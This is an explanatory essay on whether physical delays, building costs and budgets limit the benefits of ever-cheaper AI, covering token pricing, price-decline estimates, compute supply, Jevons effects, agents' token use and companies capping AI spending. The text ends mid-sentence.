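# Will physical time and cost limit what cheap machine intelligence can do?

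## What is the claim that cheap intelligence will meet physical and economic limits?

The cost of having a computer do a given intellectual task has fallen steeply since the early 2020s, and the companies that sell AI models expect it to keep falling. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the goal as abundance, with reasoning, programming and analysis priced so low that people use them for everything. One counterargument is that this abundance would not translate directly into faster discovery or economic growth. Cells take time to grow, factories take time and money to build, and companies have limited budgets even when a tool is cheap. On this view, intelligence is one input among several, and once it is plentiful, some other necessary step becomes the bottleneck, limiting the whole process because it is slow or scarce.

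### Tokens, inference and agents

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts a token at about four characters or three quarters of a word, and a 1,500-word essay at about 2,048 tokens. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Users do not see these steps, but OpenAI counts them as output along with the answer.

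To train a model, a very large number of chips process data for weeks or months to produce a file of numbers. Inference means running that file to get an answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and studying, and inference to the second an educated adult needs for a physics problem, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. The developer pays for training in advance, but inference costs money with every request, and more when the model reads and writes more text.

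That is the main reason suppliers charge by the token. The number of tokens roughly tracks how much work the chips do, whereas a flat fee per question would be the same for a one-line reply and a week-long investigation. Altman expects every model provider's business to be selling tokens, at prices that depend on the model's size and how much reasoning it does.

The week-long investigation is the work of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. It might search for a document, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, using tokens at each step. Agents now account for most model use at the companies that build them. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar reported that agentic work through the company's coding tool, Codex, accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens OpenAI itself used each week.

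Friar also wrote that customers don't want tokens for their own sake, but results such as a reviewed contract or shipped software. She proposed measuring the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, human oversight and errors. This cost can rise even when the token price falls. If the token price halves but an agent uses three times as many tokens, the tokens for the task cost 50% more.

### "Too cheap to meter"

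Altman's slogan for abundance dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he forecast an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan. Defenders of the nuclear industry later said Strauss had meant fusion, then a secret programme, not the fission reactors that utilities went on to build. Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support that reading. Days after the speech, when radio reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", Strauss repeated the prediction and compared such power to water, which was already too cheap to meter.

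The power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and customers would still have paid the rest if fuel were free. The argument about AI has the same structure, because making one input free saves only what that input used to cost.

Altman has repeatedly used the phrase "too cheap to meter", though in March 2026 he described it as one from the energy industry "that didn't quite work". In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he called intelligence too cheap to meter "well within grasp". That July he told an audience at the Federal Reserve that the AI industry seemed about to deliver it, and that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier,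 Sam Altman says*). At the BlackRock summit in Washington on March 11, 2026, he said that OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence".

The thesis behind the slogan is about more than low prices. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that intelligence and energy have long been the two limits on human progress, and that with both in abundance, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He described two ways progress might speed itself up. First, AI speeds up AI research, perhaps fitting a decade of work into a year or a month. Second, once people have built the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means, the robots could run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre construction is automated, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity.

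The abundance thesis already includes physical limits, and it does not promise that intelligence will be free. In the same March talk, Altman said that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy water. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* described a hypothetical person who could not pay an intelligence bill, and noted that if demand exceeds computing capacity, suppliers must either charge more or leave some demand unmet. Altman had made a similar point at the summit, warning that in a shortage intelligence would go to the rich or to whomever central planners chose. His remedy is to build more computing capacity. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a short post from September 2025, he speculated that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on earth, and that without more capacity someone would have to choose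 between them. He proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and expected it to take years to reach that rate.

### Three separate claims about limits

People usually state the opposing argument as a single idea, that the real world is slow. It contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One limit is that some steps take time that thinking cannot remove. A bacterial culture, for example, grows no faster for a more intelligent researcher. In *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, Quinn (2026) contrasted an agent that compiles a program and gets detailed error messages within milliseconds with an agent that has to hire someone to order a protein from a synthesis laboratory. Even if both agents are equally clever, the second learns from its mistakes far less often.

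How much this matters depends on the difference between latency, the time one step takes from start to finish, and throughput, the number of steps completed in a given period. Suppose a sourdough loaf takes a day from mixing to cooling. A baker who goes from one oven to ten can raise throughput tenfold, but each loaf still takes a day. If the baker wants to improve the recipe and changes one thing after tasting each loaf, thirty changes take thirty days. Extra ovens don't help, because these steps are serial, meaning each needs the result of the one before. The baker could instead bake thirty variants at once and taste them all the next morning, which saves about a month if the good recipe is among them. A more skilful baker will guess better and need fewer rounds of baking, but each round still takes at least a day. Much of the disagreement about AI and experiments is about how many rounds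 a very good guesser still needs.

The next claim is that physical things have to be built and paid for. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), by Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the fullest recent version. If machines did nearly all of science's computer work better and more cheaply than people, DeBardeleben argues, hypotheses and analyses would become plentiful, while instrument time and trustworthy evidence would stay scarce and hold science back. The paper calls this a "scarcity inversion". In one illustration, agents propose ten thousand compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment, and simulations reduce them to forty. The programme chooses six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two.

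Cost can limit progress even after the science has succeeded. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, cited the case of "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors treated with a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone. Scientists know how to do the same for another child, but manufacturing costs, driven up partly by regulation, make it difficult. AI companies face a similar problem in their own supply chains. Altman told the BlackRock audience that people variously blame the limited supply of computing on turbines, voltage transformers, memory-chip plants and data-centre construction, and that in each case the people he asks want more skilled tradespeople.

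The remaining claim is that buyers ration even a cheap input. Every model call and simulation still costs something, as DeBardeleben observed, so a scientific agent has to decide where to spend its next token even before any of its ideas are tested in a laboratory. The total bill can also be enormous when each token is cheap. Altman expects customers to spend tens of millions of dollars, and someday billions, on a single valuable problem, and an organisation has to weigh that spending against wages and equipment. Rationing here means that buyers stop increasing their use when another token is worth less than it costs, not that they have to cut back. That limit rises whenever the price falls or the models improve.

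The limits in these claims differ in how hard they are to change. More money can't make a culture grow faster, though a better method might make the culture unnecessary. More instruments can relieve a crowded schedule, given money and a few years. A spending limit is easier still to change, since a finance department can revise it in an afternoon.

DeBardeleben also considered the objection that choosing experiments and checking results are largely reasoning, so capable agents should make those cheaper too. DeBardeleben replied that a limit remains wherever a task needs something inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority of an institution that is accountable for a decision. This reply concedes much of the objection. If a laboratory is slow because its staff take weeks to plan experiments or analyse results, cheap intelligence can solve that problem. Only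 delays that come from interacting with the physical world, or with people who must give consent, support the case for lasting limits.

### Amodei's list of what limits intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, made the best-known attempt to sort these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay from October 2024 about what AI might achieve. He asked the reader to imagine a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model would have no body, but it could order materials, direct experiments and operate laboratory equipment through a computer.

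Amodei rejected two extreme views of what would happen next. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He thought this ignored the time it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments. The second is that data or social obstacles already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He attributed serious versions of this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, though he doubted that either fully holds it. He disagreed because he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make rapid progress.

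Between the extremes he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much extra progress a bit more intelligence brings when everything else stays the same. The idea comes from the economics of production. An air force needs planes and pilots, and one that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei then listed five factors that could play the part of the planes:

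- Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and human conversation run at their own pace, and science often needs many experiments in sequence. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can reduce.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might be no better off, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
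- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow many things that would work technically. Amodei's examples include the legal requirements on clinical trials, and he blamed regulation or misplaced fear for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
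- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many reliable transistors per square centimetre, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

The list thoroughly covers the claim about time and partly covers the need to build things, but it leaves out budgets. Amodei assumed that the machines used to train the model could run the millions of copies, and did not ask who would pay for them or what else the money might have bought. The claim about rationing therefore needs separate evidence.

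Unlike the pessimists, Amodei argued that many limits may loosen over time, because intelligence can be applied to the limits themselves. AI might devise a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or help to reform the clinical trial system. He expected intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and then to get around more of the limits, although some, such as physical laws, are permanent. He could therefore accept all five limits and still forecast that biology's most important discoveries might come ten times faster or more. He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI, which he thought likely but less consequential than many expect, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what the smarter systems could do outside AI research.

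Some readers found even this too cautious. One contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks on the list. This is a fair challenge to calling any particular delay irreducible, but it does not show that such ways exist or how long they would take to find.

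### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone on either side denies that limits exist. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, is among those who expect the fastest progress. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, quotes her as expecting superhuman agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light, probably within a year or two of starting to improve themselves. Such spacecraft would still obey physical law, but she expects the other obstacles to be overcome quickly. Epoch AI found it plausible that automated AI research would produce vastly more capable systems, but objected that almost nobody had worked out how hard the technologies are to build. It proposed taking one technology at a time, stating what AI workers can do and how fast they run, and estimating how long they would take to build it.

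Among those who expect slow change, Teslo, who writes about clinical trial policy, argued that a lack of intelligence is often not what holds up progress. She compared this to housing, which has become more expensive than ever, although the technology to build it better has existed for decades, because political will is missing. When she made this case at a dinner, an employee of an AI company answered that AI would soon be extraordinarily persuasive. They disagreed about whether human institutions are a fixed constraint or another problem that intelligence can solve. Other sceptics limit their claim to the present. Blekhman argued in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that physical, institutional and human processes set the pace of research and that AI currently improves almost none of them.

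There is little evidence that could settle the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reported no direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes could hold back progress even in AI research, which happens mostly inside computers. It noted that fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and costlier feedback from the real world. It remains unclear how much of the time and money a project now takes would still be needed if thinking cost almost nothing, and for how many years.

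## How fast is machine intelligence getting cheaper, and is it abundant?

Machine intelligence is not yet almost free, and people who discuss how fast it is getting cheaper often mean different prices, which have not moved together. Suppliers advertise a price per token. Researchers usually track the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a given test with any model available at the time. Someone who always wants the best model on sale faces another price, and someone who wants a job done pays the cost per finished task, including retries and human checking.

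| Price | What the comparison holds constant | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | The model | Slow fall, with occasional large cuts |
| Fixed capability | The score on a test | Steep fall, by most estimates at least fivefold a year |
| Best model on sale | Its place at the top of the range | No steady fall in list price since 2024; rising cost to run on tests |
| Finished task | One acceptable result | Little or no fall on average; steep fall where an older standard of work will do |

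### The price of a token

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 in three sizes. At launch, a million tokens cost $1 for input and $6 for output on Luna, the smallest; $2.50 and $15 on Terra; and $5 and $30 on Sol, the most powerful (Willison, 2026). On July 30, three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 and $12. Sol's price did not change (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), but customers could now pay double to run it up to 2.5 times as fast.

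In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI presented its price cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. Finance chief Sarah Friar said the next day that OpenAI had lowered serving costs by 20% by using Sol to help rewrite its serving software, and that another improvement had made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together those gains would justify a price cut of about 30%, so most of Luna's 80% cut must have come from other savings or thinner margins. Axios pointed to competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

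Providers rarely make large cuts to the price of a model already on sale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and first compared each model's price only with the same model's price a month later, as statistical agencies do with software. Measured this way, prices fell about 10% a year (0.10 log points) over 2025 and 2026. Most of the well-known decline in the price of machine intelligence therefore comes from new models that do an old model's work for less, and a buyer who never switches models doesn't get those savings.

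### The price of a fixed capability

In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of a given level of AI performance was falling. For six tests, it took the scores of well-known models and found the cheapest later model that did at least as well. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million tokens. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not last.

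That study compared prices per token, which makes models that write a great deal before they answer look cheaper than they are. Epoch AI's newer estimate uses the cost of answering the questions. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, took five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

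The price of reaching a given score falls at different rates in different fields, and the decline slows over time. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game puzzles. When a model first reaches a score, the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggested that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The fast early decline may also help explain why the 2025 range was so high, since many of its milestones were recent.

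Such estimates are fragile because they rest on short data series. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, used three standard statistical methods to fit trend lines to costs on one set of programming problems. The estimated time for the cost to halve was 2.43, 1.41 or 1.03 months, depending on the method. Over a year, the slowest of these rates would cut the cost about 30-fold and the fastest more than 3,000-fold.

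In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues combined price data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and estimated that the price of a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The price could fall because sellers accept smaller margins, chips get cheaper, or better algorithms need less computing for the same answer. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open models. Many companies can host the same open model, so competition should already hold its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices and estimated that better algorithms lower the price about threefold a year.

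Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the price drop. They probably are, but a steady subsidy lowers prices only once. For prices to fall 13-fold a year without technical progress, investors would have to cover 92% of the cost after one year and more than 99% after two. Gundlach and colleagues also tried to remove such effects from their estimate of the threefold gain from algorithms.

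Zhu estimates a much slower decline. Using 4,605 test scores to rate the quality of each model, Zhu found that the posted price per token at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including thousands of models that were never the cheapest option for any task, whereas Epoch AI tracked the cheapest option at each date. A customer who switches models whenever a better deal appears will see a rate closer to Epoch AI's. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original figure.

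Estimates disagree about how fast the price of machine intelligence is falling, but all of them show it falling, and even halving every year would be fast for most goods. For tasks that some model could already do two years ago, that price is becoming a minor consideration.

### The price of the best model

The price of the best model, by contrast, has not fallen steadily. In Epoch AI's price table, OpenAI's leading model went from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $15 in November 2023 and $7.50 in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. With the same weighting of three input tokens to one output token, Sol cost $11.25 in the summer of 2026, less than a third of GPT-4's price but 50% more than GPT-4o's. Sol is far more capable than either, so the buyer still gets much more for the money.

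List prices also understate what the best model costs to use, because newer models write more tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on tests was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, which they attributed to larger models and longer reasoning. The price of a given level of capability can still fall steeply during that time, because each new model reaches a score that nobody could buy before, at a high price, and the price of that score then starts to drop.

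For scientific discovery, the price of the most capable models may matter more than the price of older ones. Last year's capability, at a hundredth of the cost, is enough to read papers or clean up data, but problems that last year's models could not solve at any price require this year's models.

### The price of a finished task

A customer's bill can rise even as the token price falls, because an agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot uses 10,000 tokens to answer a question, at $10 per million, so the answer costs 10 cents. The price then falls by 80%, to $2 per million, and the same customer gives an agent a job that takes 5 million tokens. The job costs $10, a hundred times as much as the answer, though it is also a much bigger piece of work. Discounts can reduce the bill, because an agent rereads the same material many times and OpenAI takes 90% off input that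 GPT-5.6 has recently stored. If four of the five million tokens qualified for such a discount, the job would cost $2.80.

Zhu found the same pattern in market data. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling over the period the data cover, because reasoning models raised token use faster than the price per token fell. But in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, Benjamin Dichter used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task and found that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Both results can hold if buyers keep switching to more capable models. Dichter held the standard of work constant, while the models in Zhu's data changed as the market moved towards ones that use more tokens per task.

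Neither calculation includes the people who check the work. Friar's proposal to measure "the cost of a successful outcome" would include them, and it leads to a conclusion that suits a company with an expensive top model to sell: the stronger model can be the cheaper one. The reasoning is sound all the same. If attempts succeed or fail independently, and someone checks every attempt, then

expected cost = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ chance of success.

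Suppose a weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in five, a strong one costs $8 and succeeds four times in five, and checking each attempt costs $10. One good result then costs $55 on average with the weak model and $22.50 with the strong one. If tokens were free, those costs would fall to $50 and $12.50, all of it for checking. These figures are also invented, but wherever checking is expensive, lowering the failure rate saves more than lowering the model's price.

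Much professional work still needs human checking. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised Kelly Hong's trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest on sale, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Where a computer can check the work, for example by running a program's tests, the cost of checking can fall along with the other costs.

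Better software around a model can also cut the cost of a result while the model's prices stay the same. Friar reported that Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens, after changes to how the system retained its earlier reasoning and managed its context. OpenAI had not changed the model itself.

### Whether the supply is abundant

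A falling price normally suggests plentiful supply, and the supply of AI computing is growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents has grown even faster. It rose 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li).

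The difference comes from how models produce text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes two stages. The chips first process the whole request at once, which is mostly arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory. The arithmetic units often sit idle while this data arrives. A new chip with faster memory and better connections to neighbouring chips can therefore serve many more agents than its arithmetic speed alone would suggest, and Li's measure accounts for this.

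Long tasks use up that capacity quickly. In the same article, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, about the length of a long chat. For requests of 128,000 tokens, typical of an agent working through a large body of code, it was 500 million, a fortieth as much. Only the first figure was enough for all the AI text that people and companies then used.

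Demand seems to be growing faster than either measure of supply. Epoch AI estimated that demand grows roughly tenfold a year, based on the tokens that Google and other providers process. It projected that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year if the model and request length stay the same. It called these estimates highly uncertain, partly because the token totals combine small and large models, and a token from a small model takes far less computing. Use is growing even faster among heavy users. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson calculated from public prices that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. Few people outside AI laboratories use agents so heavily, but if even a small share of the world's programmers did, they would soon exhaust a capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year.

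### What holds back more computing

Memory is the tightest constraint on chip production. In March 2026, Venkat Somala reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that factories could have made more processors in 2025, but there wasn't enough high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects output through 2027 with memory still as the limiting part, and adds that slow data centre construction could leave finished chips with nowhere to run.

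A data centre costs far more to build than to run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, electricity included. At those costs, more expensive electricity would add little to the price of a token. The cost of intelligence is therefore a long way from approaching the cost of electricity, as Altman forecasts it will, and getting there depends on hardware and construction becoming far cheaper. A shortage of electricity does more harm than a high price, because a site without a grid connection produces nothing. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes AI capacity as increasingly constrained by available power, and the firm now ranks hardware by how many agents it can run per megawatt.

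Buyers still keep spending more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's summary for Epoch AI. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

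Money does not seem to limit the growth of the largest AI companies, Campbell Hutcheson concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI. The leading labs can also outbid others for computing capacity for a while, because others still use most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once the labs have taken over much of this capacity, their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry can build more. The industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year, so accelerating further would require dramatic economic changes.

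### How prices collapse during a shortage

The price of a task is the amount of computing it needs multiplied by the price of computing. A task can therefore get cheaper even when a shortage raises the price of computing, if the amount it needs falls faster. If better models cut the computing for a task to a tenth of what it was, and the rent for a chip goes up by half, the price of the task still falls by 85%.

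Customers use the computing saved in this way for longer tasks and better models, so chips can remain scarce through years of falling prices. While chips are scarce, suppliers have no reason to charge less for the best model. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, access to the most advanced capabilities would become more expensive and everyday users would shift to smaller models. Those users would not necessarily lose anything, because small models improve quickly enough to soon match today's best.

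Whether intelligence is abundant depends on how good it has to be. Li and Bye estimated that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of autumn 2026, or billions on cheaper ones. Even at the lower numbers, the agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today.

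## Why do companies' AI bills rise while prices fall, and do spending limits slow AI's use?

AI bills rise when token use grows by a larger factor than the token price falls. This happened at many companies in 2026, and some began to limit what employees could spend on AI. Their experience is the best available test of whether buyers ration even a cheap input.

### How a lower price can raise the bill

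In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. Economists now speak of a Jevons effect when a fall in the cost of using something raises total consumption instead of reducing it. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by a factor of f and the elasticity is ε, then

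new bill ÷ old bill = f^(ε − 1).

When prices fall, the bill grows if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For Amazon's early cloud computing service, researchers estimated an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013, according to *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026). At that value, a tenfold price cut raises use about 16-fold and the bill by 58%. At 0.7, a recent estimate for language models, the same cut raises use fivefold and halves the bill. Later studies of cloud computing mostly found values between 0.5 and 0.94. Demand may therefore respond less to price as a market matures, though the studies used different methods.

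A sale in the summer of 2026 looks like a clear case above the threshold. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, sold OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, at half price from July 27 to August 14. OpenAI also cut its list prices during the sale, bringing the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reported that daily token use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. At the full discounts, customers were spending about 40% more on Luna than before and more than twice as much on Terra.

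Much of that increase was not new demand, since about three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both had also gone on sale less than three weeks before the discount, so their use was probably growing anyway. Something besides price was clearly increasing use, because average daily use was 38% higher in the six days after OpenRouter's half-price offer ended than during the offer.

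### What researchers have measured

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that host the same open model at different prices. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens sold, just above the threshold. But customers who only switch to a cheaper host don't add to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. The researchers therefore read their results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run, but allowed that one might appear over several years because companies take time to decide how to use a new tool.

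Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated the 0.7 figure in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* by comparing different models on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026. They warned that it may be too low, because expensive models may have advantages that tests miss. Sellers' prices support that warning, since a company facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by charging more. Buyers responded much more strongly to quality than to price. One standard deviation of extra capability multiplied a model's share of use by about fifteen.

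*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also found that overall demand responds little to price. But it found some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap, fast models, which customers built into many more products as the price fell.

Elasticities of this size cannot explain how fast use has grown. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given quality fell 71% a year over the same period, or about 27-fold in total. With an elasticity of 0.7, that price drop would have raised use only about tenfold. The remaining growth, more than a thousandfold, must have come from other causes, such as new customers, slow responses to earlier price cuts, and models that could do work earlier ones couldn't.

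Rising AI bills are therefore only partly a Jevons effect. If most of the growth comes from models' new abilities, spending will depend more on whether models keep improving than on whether tokens keep getting cheaper. The average price OpenRouter customers paid per token fell only 17% a year, because many of them used the savings to move to better models.

### Why agents use so many tokens

Agents have added more to companies' bills than any other new AI ability. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and several other institutions, measured agents' token use by having eight models repair 500 real software faults, four times each. A repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single programming question.

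Most of these were input tokens, because the agent in the study worked in rounds and the model read the full record of earlier rounds before choosing each action. If each round adds 5,000 tokens to the record, the model reads a total of 275,000 tokens over 10 rounds and 4.1 million over 40, so four times as many rounds require about 15 times as much reading. Bai and colleagues found that input made up most of the cost even with the discount for text that a model has recently read.

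Bills for such work are hard to predict. When an agent repeated the same repair, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Experts' judgements of difficulty predicted token use poorly. About 7% of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour. The models also consistently underestimated how many tokens they would need.

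The extra tokens often didn't improve results. An agent's second-cheapest run on a problem succeeded slightly more often than its cheapest, but spending more than that brought no further gain. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. They also failed to recognise problems they could not solve. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used about two million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. For GPT-5 the difference was under half a million, so some of this waste is avoidable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that users could also substantially lower token use on some tasks by describing the job carefully.

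### From leaderboards to caps

In early 2026 some large employers encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use, according to Fortune (2026). An Amazon spokesperson then confirmed to Business Insider that the leaderboard, KiroRank, was no longer in service. The spokesperson said a group of employees had built it as an informal tracker and Amazon had never meant it to promote use for its own sake (*Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026)). Amazon now measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which cites the Financial Times.

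Meta also dropped a leaderboard called Claudenomics, named after Anthropic's models. The Miami Herald, citing Fortune, reports that it had tracked token use across 85,000 employees and singled out the top 250.

Uber reportedly used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April, after Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spread among roughly 5,000 engineers faster than the company had forecast (Orosa, in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*). Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, confirmed to The Information that the company had overspent and had to revisit its assumptions.

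On June 2 an Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg that employees could now spend at most $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool (Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026)). The limit covers only agentic coding software, and employees can ask permission to exceed it. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer who uses two tools could still spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American software engineers. According to Orosa, heavy users had been spending about $2,000 a month. Anyone who split that evenly between two tools would stay under both caps.

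Concern about costs was widespread by then. That same week, Altman told CNBC that companies' worry about AI spending was "the most fair criticism of AI so far" (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)).

Most companies, however, spend very little on AI. Ramp (2026), a corporate card and bill payment firm, tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 American businesses. Its June figures put monthly spending per employee at about $7,500 among the top 1% of companies, $611 among the top 10%, and $11.38 at the median company (The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). A later Ramp report put the median within the top 1% at $7,401. TechInformed noted that this figure includes rented graphics chips and other infrastructure, so a small start-up that sells an AI product can rank among the heaviest spenders because of its customers' usage.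 The figure therefore doesn't measure how much a typical employee at such a company uses AI.

### When a result is worth its cost

A leaderboard rewards people for using more tokens and a cap limits how many they can use, but neither takes account of what the tokens produce. A buyer who wanted value for money would decide task by task and use AI when

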